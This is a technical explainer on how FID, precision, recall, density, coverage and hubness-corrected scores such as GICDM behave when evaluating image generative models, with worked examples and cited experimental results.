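Vashist and colleagues report that recall peaks at two steps and then declines, which they call counterintuitive. But the decline is only 0.01, and the values for two and four steps are equal after rounding. Extra steps may refine each image without adding variety, in which case recall should level off. It is stranger that the two-step version has the highest recall in the whole benchmark, given its mediocre FID.

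They also object that one-step IMM has higher recall than DiT-XL/2 (0.38 against 0.35) although it is worse on every other score. This ranking may be an error, since the balls around scattered, poor images are large. It may also be partly correct, because they ran every model at its developers' default settings, which for DiT-XL/2 include guidance, and guidance reduces variety. BigGAN's precision is similarly surprising, since it is about the same as Drifting-L's although BigGAN's FID is far worse (6.67 against 1.24).

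Vashist and colleagues decided which rankings were wrong partly by using Chamfer distance, a metric they propose in the same paper, which averages the distances between nearest real and generated images. They collected no human ratings. The benchmark can't establish which metric is right when Chamfer distance and recall disagree.

In one case, recall matches the researchers' visual impression better than FID does. BigGAN has a better FID than one-step IMM, but IMM's images look more varied, and its recall is 0.38, compared with 0.06 for BigGAN.

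### What each combination suggests

Vashist and colleagues also computed FID in their test on missing classes, and they ran a second test that kept every class but changed the proportions. The tests show how FID, precision and recall respond to a known fault. All three scores use Inception-v3 here, with k = 3 for precision and recall.

| Set of 50,000 photographs | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
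| All 1,000 classes equally common | 0.76 | 0.757 | 0.711 |
| 100 classes make up 90% of the images | 26.64 | 0.768 | 0.740 |
| Only 100 classes remain | 35.46 | 0.752 | 0.362 |

FID rises sharply for both damaged sets, but it can't distinguish rare classes from missing ones. Recall does separate these cases, but it doesn't detect the wrong proportions and even rises slightly for the set that has them.

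To read the three scores of a real model, evaluators should compare each with the score of held-out real images under the same settings. The combinations then suggest different faults:

| FID | Precision | Recall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Near or above real images | Well below | Lost variety, often from truncation or guidance |
| Poor | Well below | Near real images | Many faulty images |
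| Poor | Near real images | Near real images | Wrong proportions, or a slight fault shared by most images |
| Good | Near or above real images | Well below | Data with little variation, as with the lemons |
| Good | Well below | Well below | A model tuned on FID, or scores from different networks |

For example, in the tests by Yang and colleagues, real validation photographs had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66. The generator pMF-L had a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.56 and an FID of 2.72, which fits the first row. After tuning on the features of three networks, including Inception-v3, its precision was 0.76, its recall 0.67 and its FID 0.78. Its precision fell towards that of real photographs, so the drop does not indicate worse images.

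FID is more trustworthy than precision and recall when the proportions of different kinds of images matter, as in a data set for training a classifier, and when someone may have raised precision by repeating images that are likely to count as realistic. For measuring realism, Stein and colleagues prefer a Fréchet distance computed with a good feature network over precision. They advise against using Inception-v3 as that network, because the resulting distances ranked diffusion models below GANs even though people found the diffusion models' images more realistic.

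Precision and recall are more useful when two models have nearly the same FID, when a developer has changed truncation or guidance, or when a developer wants to know which fault to fix. They can also be used to check a model tuned on FID, if the evaluator computes them with a network that wasn't used in training. When the scores reflect a real trade-off, the choice of model depends on its use. A developer can accept low recall when generating a few attractive pictures, but not when generating varied training data.

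## Errors caused by outliers and oversized balls

In the four-point example, the most isolated real sample had the largest ball, even though an isolated sample provides the weakest evidence about the space around it. A point at the edge of such a ball still counts as much as a point near the centres of fifty balls.

A large ball takes up much more space than its radius suggests. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* points out that volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, where d is the number of dimensions. In 32 dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2³², or about 4.3 billion. This affects every sample in a sparse region, not only extreme outliers.

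### A real outlier can raise a bad model's precision

Naeem and colleagues tested how a single outlier affects precision. They drew real samples from a standard Gaussian in 64 dimensions, and generated samples from the same Gaussian with its centre shifted by μ in every coordinate. Precision correctly fell as the shift grew in either direction. They then added one real sample with the value 3 in every coordinate. Once μ exceeded 0.5, precision began to rise again, although the generated samples were still moving away from the real distribution.

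The outlier is about 25 units from a typical real sample and more than 20 from the nearest ones, so its ball has a radius above 20. When μ is 1, a typical generated sample is about 18 units from the outlier, which puts nearly all of the model's output inside this one ball.

A real generator is unlikely to drift towards one odd photograph, but a data set contains many moderately isolated ones. Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, measured how these affect the precision score of ADM, Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model. They set aside the 5% of ImageNet photographs farthest from their neighbours, scored ADM against the others, and then gradually swapped the isolated photographs back in. When these made up 5% of the reference set, precision had risen by 0.2.

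An ordinary reference set contains about the same share of isolated photographs, so published scores are probably inflated too. Some of the rise is legitimate, because a good model also produces unusual images that had no match before, but producing them at the natural rate would add only about 0.05 to the score. Most of the rest probably comes from other images that happen to fall inside the large balls.

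An evaluator can check for this error by counting the generated samples in each real ball. For a perfect model the average is kM/N, where M is the number of generated samples and N the number of real ones. If the two sets are the same size and k = 3, the average is three per ball. If a few balls contain thousands, the evaluator should look at the photographs at their centres and compute precision again without those photographs.

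### Scattered bad samples raise recall

Recall is more exposed to outliers than precision, because its balls surround generated samples, and models tend to produce more outliers than a data set contains. Naeem and colleagues repeated the Gaussian test with the outlier in the generated set. Recall began to rise when μ fell below −0.4, because the other generated samples were moving away from the outlier and its ball grew until it contained the real data.

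They found the same effect in StyleGAN images of celebrity faces (CelebA) and bedrooms (LSUN). They ranked the generated images by distance to the k-th nearest generated neighbour and set aside the most isolated eleventh, which contained more distorted and atypical images. Adding this eleventh back raised recall by more than 11% on the faces and 15% on the bedrooms. If recall started at 0.50, an 11% rise would add 0.055, several times the difference that random seeds could explain in the SiT experiment.

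A developer who filters out a model's worst images may therefore see recall fall without any loss of variety. To measure how much a recall score depends on such images, an evaluator can use the same ranking to remove the most isolated tenth of the generated set, then score the rest. The evaluator can then look at the removed images to decide which score is fairer. The lower recall is fairer if they are mostly broken, and the higher one if they are good pictures of unusual things.

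### Recall misses kinds of sample that become rare

Recall falls when a model stops producing some kinds of sample, but it responds much less when the model still produces every kind and makes most of them rarely. Naeem and colleagues tested both cases with ten Gaussian clusters in 64 dimensions. When they removed clusters from the generated set one at a time, recall fell steadily. When they instead moved samples from nine clusters to the tenth, reducing all nine together, recall did not change until the tenth held 90% of the samples, and it dropped suddenly when only that cluster was left.

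The same thing happened with handwritten digits. The "generated" set consisted of real MNIST images, with a growing share of zeros, and recall did not reflect the loss of variety until more than 90% of the images were zeros.

This happens because the balls grow. Suppose a model produces 100 images of some digit instead of 1,000. There are a tenth as many balls, but each is larger and contains about ten times as many real images of that digit. A real image therefore still lies in k generated balls on average, by the ranking argument used earlier for a perfect model. This stops being true only when the model produces hardly any images of the digit.

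This also explains why recall did not detect the wrong proportions of ImageNet classes in the test by Vashist and colleagues. As the 100 favoured classes grew from 10% to 60% of the set, recall never changed by more than 0.003. Even when they reached 90%, each of the other 900 classes still had five or six photographs.

The support definition ignores proportions, so this is an error only for someone who needs to know that a kind of image has become rare. If the data is labelled, the evaluator can run a classifier over the generated images and compare each class's share with its share in the real data. This doesn't help with a model that takes the class as an input, because the evaluator chooses those shares. For such a model, the evaluator has to compare the shares of different kinds of image within a class, such as clusters of feature vectors.

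### Different data with perfect scores

Vashist and colleagues constructed a small example in which two visibly different sets get perfect scores. The real set is the five corners of a regular pentagon, all one unit from the centre. The generated set is the centre point plus the corners of the same pentagon after it is rotated by 36 degrees and enlarged by a factor of √5/2 ≈ 1.12.

With k = 1, each real ball has a radius of 1.18, the side length of the first pentagon. The centre point is one unit from every real corner, so it lies in all five balls. Each outer generated point is 0.66 from its two nearest real corners, so it lies in two. Precision is therefore 1.00. The generated balls have a radius of 1.12, and the one around the centre contains every real corner, so recall is also 1.00. The researchers chose the enlargement so that the two sets also have the same mean and covariance, which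 makes the Fréchet distance zero.

They conclude that these scores are unreliable even in simple cases, but the example is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The outer generated points are closer to the real ones (0.66) than the real ones are to each other (1.18). If five points are all an evaluator knows about the real distribution, it is reasonable to accept a sixth point that lies among them. With thousands of points along the outline of each pentagon, the balls would be tiny and both scores would fall close to zero, because the outlines cross at only ten places. The scores can't detect differences smaller than the spacing of the samples, which is wide in image data.

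Vashist and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure how much this matters for photographs. They took 5,000 images from LAION-5B, a collection of pictures from the web, and compressed them with Stable Diffusion's image encoder. They then added random noise of standard deviation σ to each compressed image and decoded it, which gave a visibly degraded copy. The clean images served as the real set and the degraded copies as the generated set, with DINOv2 features and k = 3.

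Precision and recall were both 1.00 at every noise level from 0.10 to 0.225. The features did reflect the damage, since the average distance from the degraded images to their nearest clean ones rose by 11% between the lowest and highest levels, but the yes-or-no test discarded that information. A degraded copy fails the test only if it falls outside every ball, and the ball around its own original extends to the third-nearest of 4,999 other pictures, which may be quite different from the original.

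When they repeated the test with ImageNet photographs and Inception-v3 features, precision did fall, but only to 0.96 at the highest noise level.

The test is unusually easy to pass because each generated image is a copy of a reference image, so before any damage it sits at the centre of a ball. A generator's flawed images are not normally copies, and many start near an edge or outside, where slight damage could matter more. A fairer test would degrade a second set of real photographs that doesn't overlap with the reference set and compare their precision before and after the damage. If the two values are close, precision can't detect that kind of damage with those features and that sample size.

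### Density and coverage

The best-known repair is the pair of scores that Naeem and colleagues proposed, density and coverage. Both use only the balls around real samples, on the grounds that real data have fewer outliers. With N real samples and M generated ones,

density = (1/kM) Σ (number of real balls that contain y), summed over all generated samples y

coverage = (1/N) × (number of real balls that contain at least one generated sample)

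Density replaces precision's yes-or-no test with a count of the real samples' balls that contain each generated sample, so generated samples score higher where real samples are crowded. A single outlier's ball adds only 1/k to a generated sample's score, whereas in precision it can decide the result alone. Coverage replaces recall and uses balls only around real samples, so an unusual generated sample can't inflate it by having a large ball.

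Both scores are easy to compute for the four-point example, with real samples at 0, 1, 3 and 7. The table gives each generated sample's contribution to density, which is the number of balls that contain it divided by k.

| Generated sample | Balls, k = 1 | Contribution, k = 1 | Balls, k = 2 | Contribution, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
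| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average (density) | | 1 | | 1.125 |

Coverage is 1 in both cases, since every real ball contains a generated sample. At k = 2, the ball around 7 reaches as far as 13, so all four samples count equally toward precision, while the two doubtful ones add much less to density than the other two. At k = 1, however, an outlier's ball counts in full toward density. Density is then 1 even though the sample at 12 lies outside every ball, because the sample at 0.5 counts twice. Precision is 3/4 because the sample at 12 is counted as a miss.

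#### Scores for a perfect model

Unlike precision and recall, these scores have known expected values when the real and generated distributions are identical. By the earlier ranking argument, each sample from a perfect model lies in k real balls on average, and dividing by k gives an expected density of 1.

For coverage, take one real sample and sort all the others, real and generated, by their distance from it. There are N − 1 real and M generated ones. The ball extends to the k-th nearest real sample, so it contains no generated sample only if the k nearest samples of either kind are all real. With identical distributions, every order is equally likely. The nearest sample is real with probability (N − 1)/(M + N − 1), the next with probability (N − 2)/(M + N − 2), and so on. The expected coverage is therefore

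1 − [(N − 1)(N − 2)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)(M + N − 2)…(M + N − k)]

When the sets are large and equal in size, each of the k factors is close to 1/2, so coverage tends to 1 − 1/2^k. That is 0.5 at k = 1, 0.875 at k = 3 and 0.969 at k = 5.

Neither result depends on the shape of the data or the number of dimensions, so Naeem and colleagues could choose their settings by the rule that a perfect model should score above 0.95 on coverage. They settled on k = 5 with 10,000 samples in each set. On identical Gaussians in 64 dimensions, they measured a density of 1.06 and a coverage of 0.97, whereas precision and recall had been below 0.7.

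The formula also applies to sets of unequal size. With 10,000 real and 50,000 generated images, each factor is about 1/6, so a perfect model's coverage at k = 3 is 0.995, compared with 0.875 for equal sets. Coverage values are therefore comparable only between evaluations with the same k and the same ratio of generated to real samples.

#### What the repair fixes

Coverage largely solves the problem of scattered samples. Adding the isolated StyleGAN images changed coverage by less than 2%, while it changed recall by more than 11%. The small change in coverage also suggests that these images contributed little real variety.

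Coverage also detects kinds of sample that have become rare. In the ten-cluster test and on the digits, it declined gradually as one kind took over. The formula predicts how fast. Suppose that clusters are well separated and that the model produces one of them at r times its natural rate. A real sample in that cluster is then covered with probability 1 − 1/(1 + r)^k. For ten equally common clusters with k = 5, this gives:

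| Share of the favoured cluster | Expected coverage |
|---|---|
| 10% (correct proportions) | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.10 |

Coverage declines slowly at first, falling by only 0.07 when a model puts half its output in one cluster. A smaller k makes coverage more sensitive. For a cluster that the model produces at half the natural rate, coverage is 10% below a perfect model's value at k = 5 and 33% below it at k = 1. A larger k brings a perfect model's score near 1 but makes moderate faults harder to detect.

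Density improves on precision less clearly. Naeem and colleagues report that their single outlier hardly affected it. In a similar test with 25,000 samples in 32 dimensions, *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* found that one real outlier still distorted density. When several outliers lie in the same area, their large balls overlap, and s of them can add s/k to a sample's score. As Park and Kim returned isolated photographs to the reference set in their ADM experiment, density rose less than precision at first but more by the end.

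### The faults of density and coverage

Density has no fixed maximum. A generated sample could lie in all N real balls, which would give it a score of N/k, or 10,000 for 50,000 real images and k = 5. Samples in crowded regions can therefore compensate for samples that resemble nothing real. A model with a density of 2.5 could replace 60% of its images with noise and still score 1, the same as a perfect model.

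Such values are common. The following scores for ImageNet models come from Park and Kim, who used k = 3 for precision and recall and k = 5 for density and coverage. ADM-G is ADM with classifier guidance.

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 4.95 | 0.681 | 0.688 | 1.52 | 0.876 |
| ADM-G | 4.58 | 0.818 | 0.606 | 2.07 | 0.956 |
| BigGAN | 8.12 | 0.874 | 0.403 | 2.48 | 0.945 |

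BigGAN's density of 2.48 means that its images lie where many real balls overlap, not that they are more than twice as realistic as photographs. Sometimes outliers create the overlap. People easily recognised RESFLOW's CIFAR-10 images as fake, yet *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* reports a density of 2.47 for the model, which it attributes to outliers among the real images. Reporting precision next to density reveals part of the problem, since 1 minus precision is the share of generated samples that lie in no ball.

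The coverage column is also misleading. With guidance, recall falls as expected, but coverage rises. Coverage is also higher for BigGAN than for unguided ADM, although BigGAN's recall is far lower. A ball counts as covered whether it contains one generated sample or a thousand, and one sample can cover many balls. A model that concentrates its output where real balls overlap can therefore cover most of them with little variety. When Park and Kim varied the guidance strength from 0.5 to 10, precision and recall traded off as expected, but density and coverage showed no clear relationship with guidance strength.

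They isolated the effect with two 64-dimensional Gaussians with the same centre. As they raised the generated variance from 0.2 to the correct value of 1, coverage stayed at 1, so it did not reveal that the narrow models lacked variety. Density reached nearly 1,000, which means the average generated sample lay in almost half of the 10,000 real balls.

Coverage can fail to distinguish a current model from a perfect one. Using 10,000 images in each set, Vashist and colleagues measured coverage for iMF-XL/2 of 0.50 at k = 1, 0.88 at k = 3 and 0.97 at k = 5, the same values the formula gives for identical distributions. Recall at k = 1 did show the model's shortfall.

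Scattered output inflates recall, while concentrated output inflates coverage, so computing both is worthwhile. When recall is well below its real-data value but coverage is near its perfect value, the model has probably lost variety, as with BigGAN. When recall is near its real-data value but coverage is well below its perfect value, the evaluator should look for broken images with large balls.

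Neither density nor coverage solves the problem of small differences. On the pentagons, coverage is 1.00, and density is 2.50 because the five outer points lie in two balls each and the centre point lies in five, a total of 15 over six points. On the degraded LAION images, coverage stayed at 0.99 or above and density only fell from 1.21 to 1.18. Density did better on ImageNet, where it fell from 1.13 to 0.93 as the noise increased, a larger change than in any other ball-based score. Vashist and colleagues describe both scores as nearly unchanged too, which is fair for coverage but not for density.

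### Testing a score before relying on it

An evaluator can check for these errors with real data alone, before scoring any model. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* splits CIFAR-10 into two halves, each with 2,500 images per class, then treats one half as generated and damages it in a controlled way. The usual test uses pure noise images, and precision passes it because they fall outside the balls around real images. Milder damage is a harder test and more closely resembles the errors generators make.

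| Change | Fidelity score should | Diversity score should | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a growing share of the generated half with noise | Fall in proportion | Fall | Coverage falls slowly, to about 0.87 at one half with k = 5 |
| Replace most classes in the generated half with one class | Stay the same | Fall steadily | Recall barely moves until the end |
| Degrade every image in the generated half slightly | Fall | Stay the same or fall | Precision may not move |
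| Add a few isolated images to the real half | Barely move | Barely move | Precision and density rise |

The evaluator should repeat each test over several random splits and decide beforehand how large a change counts as a pass. Räisä and colleagues set such criteria in advance for their own checks, and every fidelity and diversity score they tested failed many of those checks.

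## Errors that appear in high dimensions

In a plane, the ball around a sample covers a small patch, but feature vectors have 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions. *Choosing ℓp norms in high-dimensional spaces based on hub analysis* explains that every point in a high-dimensional space is at almost the same distance from every other, so a sample's nearest neighbour is barely nearer than a random sample. The ball's radius is therefore nearly the distance between two unrelated samples. This effect, called distance concentration, enlarges every ball, not only those around outliers.

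### Two spheres that never touch

In *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023) tested precision and recall on a case where the correct scores are obvious. They spread the real samples evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and the generated samples over the surface of a sphere of radius r with the same centre. Unless r is exactly 1, the surfaces never touch, so both scores should be 0. In two dimensions, both scores peaked around r = 1, as expected. In high dimensions, precision was high whenever the generated sphere was inside the real one, and recall was high whenever it was outside.

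The squared distance between two vectors x and y is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y. In high dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so the last term is close to zero. Dropping it gives three typical distances:

- between two real samples, √2
- between two generated samples, r√2
- between a real and a generated sample, √(1 + r²)

When r is below 1, the distance between a real and a generated sample is smaller than the distance between two real samples and larger than the distance between two generated samples. Generated samples therefore fall inside the real balls, and precision goes to 1. No generated ball reaches a real sample, so recall goes to 0. When r is above 1, the inequalities reverse, so precision goes to 0 and recall goes to 1.

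The dropped term matters when r is very close to 1, because the radius of a ball depends on the nearest neighbours and not on typical ones. Take 10,000 samples of each kind in 4,096 dimensions, with k = 5. The cosine of the angle between two random directions then has a standard deviation of 1/√4096 = 1/64. A sample's fifth-nearest neighbour is about 3.3 standard deviations out, with a cosine of 0.051, so the real balls have a radius of √(2 − 0.103) ≈ 1.38 instead of 1.41. Treating the cosines as normally distributed, and all balls in a set as equal in size, gives these approximate values:

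| r | Real balls containing a typical generated sample | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4,300 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.98 | 195 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 1.00 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A model whose samples lie 2% inside the real sphere and one whose samples lie 2% outside it get opposite scores, even though both miss by the same distance. A model 5% inside also gets far higher precision than the one 2% outside, although its samples are farther from the real sphere.

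Collecting more data hardly helps. Shrinking the balls in this example to a radius of 1 would take more than 10²⁵⁰ samples. In the simulations of Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, larger sets reduced the asymmetry in 16 dimensions but made no visible difference above 64 dimensions. The asymmetry also appeared with cubes, Gaussians and other values of k.

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed also state that precision goes to 1 for any smooth distribution that fills the inside of the real sphere. This is too strong, because in 4,096 dimensions nearly all the points spread evenly through a solid ball lie within 0.1% of its surface, where the calculation above gives a precision of about 0.65 at k = 1. Their proof requires a real sample with no other real sample within √2, but half of the sphere's surface is within √2 of any given point on it. The result does hold when there is a fixed gap between the two spheres.

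The same geometry explains why Park and Kim measured a density of nearly 1,000 for the overly narrow Gaussian in the previous section. In 64 dimensions, two samples from a standard Gaussian are typically √128 ≈ 11.3 apart. A sample from a Gaussian with variance 0.2 is only about √(64 × 1.2) ≈ 8.8 from a real sample, so it lies inside the balls around a great many real samples.

### Washed-out photographs with high precision

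Real feature vectors don't lie on a sphere, and they vary in far fewer independent directions than they have dimensions. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed therefore repeated the test with photographs from CelebA and CIFAR-10. They treated training images as the output of a model and test images as the real data. Each set had 10,000 images, and they used VGG-16 features and k = 5.

The first experiment changed the feature vectors directly, multiplying each one's offset from the mean by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Shrinking the set gave much higher precision than stretching it, but lower recall.

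They then scaled the contrast of the photographs themselves by factors from 0 to 2. Images at a contrast of 0.4 look washed out, yet on both data sets they had higher precision than unaltered photographs. Heavily over-exposed images, at a contrast of 2, had higher recall than the washed-out ones, although their subjects were equally varied. Features from a network with random weights gave the same pattern, so training on ImageNet is not the cause.

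A generator can plausibly make this kind of error. If its images are a little too bland or too similar to each other, their features probably lie closer to the mean than those of real images, and this fault raises precision.

### Symmetric precision and recall

The direction of the error depends on which set has the balls, so Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed compute each score both ways and keep the lower value. Their complement of precision is the share of generated samples whose own ball contains at least one real sample. The complement of recall is coverage. Then

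symmetric precision = min(precision, complement of precision)

symmetric recall = min(recall, coverage)

When the generated samples lie on a sphere slightly inside the real one, precision is 1. The balls around the generated samples are too small to reach any real sample, so the complement is 0 and symmetric precision is correctly 0. In the contrast test, both symmetric scores stayed below 0.5 for the washed-out and the over-exposed images.

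Symmetric precision requires real and generated sets of equal size. Vashist and colleagues scored growing sets of real photographs against 10,000 others at k = 1. Precision stayed the same, but symmetric precision fell from 0.50 with 10,000 photographs to 0.25 with 30,000 and 0.17 with 50,000. The drop comes from set size, not image quality. At k = 1, the ball around a generated sample contains a real sample only if that generated sample's nearest neighbour across both sets is real. With N real and M generated samples from the same distribution, the probability of this is N/(M + N − 1), which matches the three measured scores.

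Symmetric precision can also fall because a model lacks variety. When a model's samples are crowded together, the balls around them are tiny and may contain no real sample, even if every generated sample is good. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) reports that symmetric precision is low for a narrow Gaussian even in one dimension, where its samples lie in the middle of the real data.

Symmetric scores still fail when a model's samples lie too far inwards in one place and too far outwards in another. Salvy and colleagues drew real samples from a 60/40 mixture of two spheres, and swapped the radii and the proportions for the generated samples. The two sets don't overlap, but in high dimensions every standard score rose above 0, including the symmetric ones.

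To see why in a simplified case, suppose the two spheres are far apart, and 40% of the generated samples lie just inside the first real sphere and 60% just outside the second. Precision counts only the inner samples and the complement only the outer ones, so they are 0.4 and 0.6. The minimum is 0.4, but the correct value is 0. Requiring each sample to pass both tests would give 0 in this example, but neither paper tries this.

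### Hubs and antihubs

A sample's k-occurrence is the number of other samples that have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average is always k, because each sample has k nearest neighbours. Salvy and colleagues counted 5-occurrences for 20,000 samples from a Gaussian. In four dimensions, the counts were nearly symmetric around 5. In 32 dimensions, a few samples had very high counts and many had a count of zero. Researchers call the samples with high counts hubs, those with a count of zero antihubs, and the effect hubness.

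For a Gaussian, hubness follows from the distance formula. With the last term close to zero, the squared distance between two samples is about ‖x‖² + ‖y‖². A sample slightly closer to the centre is therefore slightly closer to all the other samples. When all distances are similar, this small difference makes it a near neighbour of many samples. Deleting the hubs doesn't help, because the next most central samples become hubs.

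Hubs arise from a density gradient, meaning that samples become more crowded in some direction. A sample's nearest neighbours tend to lie on its more crowded side, so samples in the densest regions become neighbours of many others. High dimension alone doesn't produce hubs. Salvy and colleagues found none among samples spread evenly over a sphere, even in high dimensions. The edge of a distribution has the same effect as a gradient, since all the neighbours of a sample at the edge lie further in. In high dimensions, almost everything is near an edge. In a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, only 0.003% of the volume is more than 0.05 from every face. Adding samples doesn't remove hubness, because the gradient is a property of the distribution.

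Hubness inflates coverage because a generated hub lies in many real balls. In the sphere example at r = 0.95, one generated sample lies in about 4,300 of the 10,000 real balls, so ten such samples would bring coverage above 0.99.

Antihubs lower precision. A new sample from the real distribution is as likely to be an antihub as any existing one, and an antihub lies in no real ball, so it counts as unrealistic. A perfect model's expected precision is therefore 1 minus the expected share of antihubs. Real ImageNet photographs scored only 0.76 at k = 3 because about 24% of them were effectively antihubs. If the balls had overlapped independently, the score would have been 0.95.

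Salvy and colleagues measured hubness at k = 5 in the networks that evaluators use. The middle column below shows how often the most popular 1% of samples appear as neighbours, as a multiple of the average. Without hubness, this multiple would be slightly above 2, and fewer than 1% of samples would be antihubs. The ranges cover CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ and LSUN-Bedroom.

| Network | Dimensions | Popularity of the top 1% | Antihubs |
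|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 9.8–16.6 | 20–31% |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 5.7–12.9 | 20–28% |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 4.4–6.5 | 10–14% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 8.0–10.1 | 20–26% |

Music recordings show the effect too. With features from the audio network CLAP, the most popular 1% of recordings appeared 4.9 times as often as average, and 9% were antihubs.

### How GICDM rescales distances

*A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces* (Feldbauer and Flexer, 2018) describes many ways to reduce hubness for tasks such as classification and retrieval. These methods work within one data set, but evaluating a generative model involves two, real and generated, and the generated samples must not change the distances between real ones. GICDM (Generative Iterative Contextual Dissimilarity Measure) adapts one of the older methods, ICDM, to this case.

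It starts with the real set. Let μᵢ be the average distance from real sample i to its K nearest real neighbours, and let μ̄ be the average of all the μᵢ. Each distance d between samples i and j becomes

new distance = d × μ̄ / √(μᵢ μⱼ)

This stretches distances where samples are crowded and shrinks them where samples are sparse. If μ̄ is 2, for example, two samples in a crowded region with μ = 1 move from 1 unit apart to 2, while two in a sparse region with μ = 4 move from 4 units apart to 2. The method recalculates the averages and repeats the step ten times. By then, every sample's average was within 0.17% of the overall mean in all 16 combinations of network and image data set that Salvy and colleagues tried. Equal averages imply equal estimated density, so no density gradient remains to create hubs.

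The result is a scaling factor δᵢ for each real sample, and the final distance between two real samples is d × δᵢ × δⱼ. Each generated sample then gets its own factor, chosen so that its average rescaled distance to its nearest real neighbours equals the common value for real samples. This factor depends only on the real set, so adding or removing other generated samples doesn't change it.

Used alone, this step would make bad samples look realistic, because it moves any generated sample to a normal distance from the real data. GICDM therefore compares the sample's factor with the average factor of its real neighbours. It rejects the sample if the relative difference exceeds the 95th percentile of the same difference among real samples. A rejected sample gets a fidelity of zero and can't cover any real sample.

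A bad sample can still pass the check by coincidence if it is as far from its real neighbours as they are from their own. This is unlikely to happen at two different neighbourhood sizes, so the method runs the check with both 10 and 100 neighbours when k is 5. The filter is designed to reject about 5% of real samples at each size, so it also rejects a similar share of a perfect model's samples, and some scores then peak at around 0.9 instead of 1.

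### Does the correction work?

GICDM removes most of the hubness from the real data. Across 17 combinations of data set and network, its ICDM step lowered the average popularity of the top 1% of points from 8.8 to 1.7 and the share of antihubs from 20% to almost zero. It reduced hubness more than any of the six other methods in all 17 combinations. One of those methods, which Vashist and colleagues used in their benchmark, scales every vector to length 1. It lowered the average popularity of the top 1% only to 6.0 and made no difference on ImageNet with DINOv2.

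In the test with two spheres, every score stayed at 0 after the correction. Salvy and colleagues also ran the 30 artificial checks of Räisä and colleagues, mainly to see the effect on Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage, versions of density and coverage that limit the influence of any single sample. With GICDM, Clipped Density passed 23 checks, up from 18, and Clipped Coverage passed 22, also up from 18.

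Part of this gain depends on a disputed criterion. One check compares real samples from a standard Gaussian with generated samples from a narrower one. In the original version, the correct result was high fidelity in any number of dimensions. Salvy and colleagues changed the correct result to low fidelity for 64 dimensions, because the narrow Gaussian's samples lie in a central region that contains almost no real samples. Their criterion suits someone who wants generated samples to resemble typical real ones. The original is correct under the support definition, because a Gaussian has nonzero probability in every region.

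The evidence from images doesn't depend on that choice. Guidance should raise fidelity and reduce variety. In tests of DiT-XL/2 on ImageNet with DINOv2 features, guidance raised Clipped Coverage from 0.64 to 0.83 without the correction, but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.55 with the correction. Clipped Density rose in both cases. On LSUN-Bedroom, the generated image that appeared most often as a near neighbour was among the five nearest neighbours of 64 real photographs before the correction. After the correction, this was true for only four photographs, which looked more like the generated image than most of the 64 did.

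In most cases, GICDM also improved agreement with the human error rates that Stein and colleagues collected. Each cell gives the correlation before and after the correction.

| Features | Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | LSUN-Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Clipped Density | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 0.80 |
| DINOv2 | Symmetric precision | 0.87 → 0.97 | 0.61 → 0.76 | 0.99 → 0.98 |
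| DINOv3 | Clipped Density | 0.82 → 0.95 | 0.67 → 0.82 | 0.94 → 0.97 |
| DINOv3 | Symmetric precision | 0.86 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.94 → 0.95 |

Clipped Density gained more with DINOv3, which has more hubness. With only about ten models per data set, the smaller changes could be due to chance, and no score correlated significantly with human judgement on FFHQ. Even without GICDM, symmetric precision had a strong positive correlation with human judgement on CIFAR-10, where ordinary DINOv2 precision had a strong negative one. Symmetric precision always equalled the complement in these tests, so the improvement comes entirely from placing the balls around the generated samples.

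GICDM is unsuitable for ordinary precision and density. In a test on real CIFAR-10 images, both scores correctly fell as bad samples replaced good ones, but they failed the same test once GICDM was applied. Salvy and colleagues suspect that outliers in the real data cause the failure. When they removed the limit on ball size from Clipped Density, the correction stopped helping that score too.

GICDM also can't fix a distance that doesn't reflect the relevant fault, such as an error in one column of a wide table. With 50,000 samples in each set, computing all the scores in the study took about 30 minutes on one H100 graphics processor.

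### What an evaluator can check

The ball calculation already finds each real sample's k nearest neighbours, so counting how many of these lists each sample appears in takes almost no extra computation. The evaluator can report the share of samples that appear in no list, and the average count for the 1% that appear most often, divided by k. *A computational study on outliers in world music* made a similar count for 8,200 recordings, using the 60 nearest neighbours of each. Of these recordings, 129 each appeared in more than 1,000 lists, and 3,332 (41%) appeared in none.

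To check whether hubs are inflating coverage, the evaluator does the same count for generated samples, finding how many real balls contain each one. This count should average k for a perfect model. If some samples lie in hundreds of balls, the evaluator should look at those images and recompute coverage without them. A large drop means that a few images accounted for much of the score.

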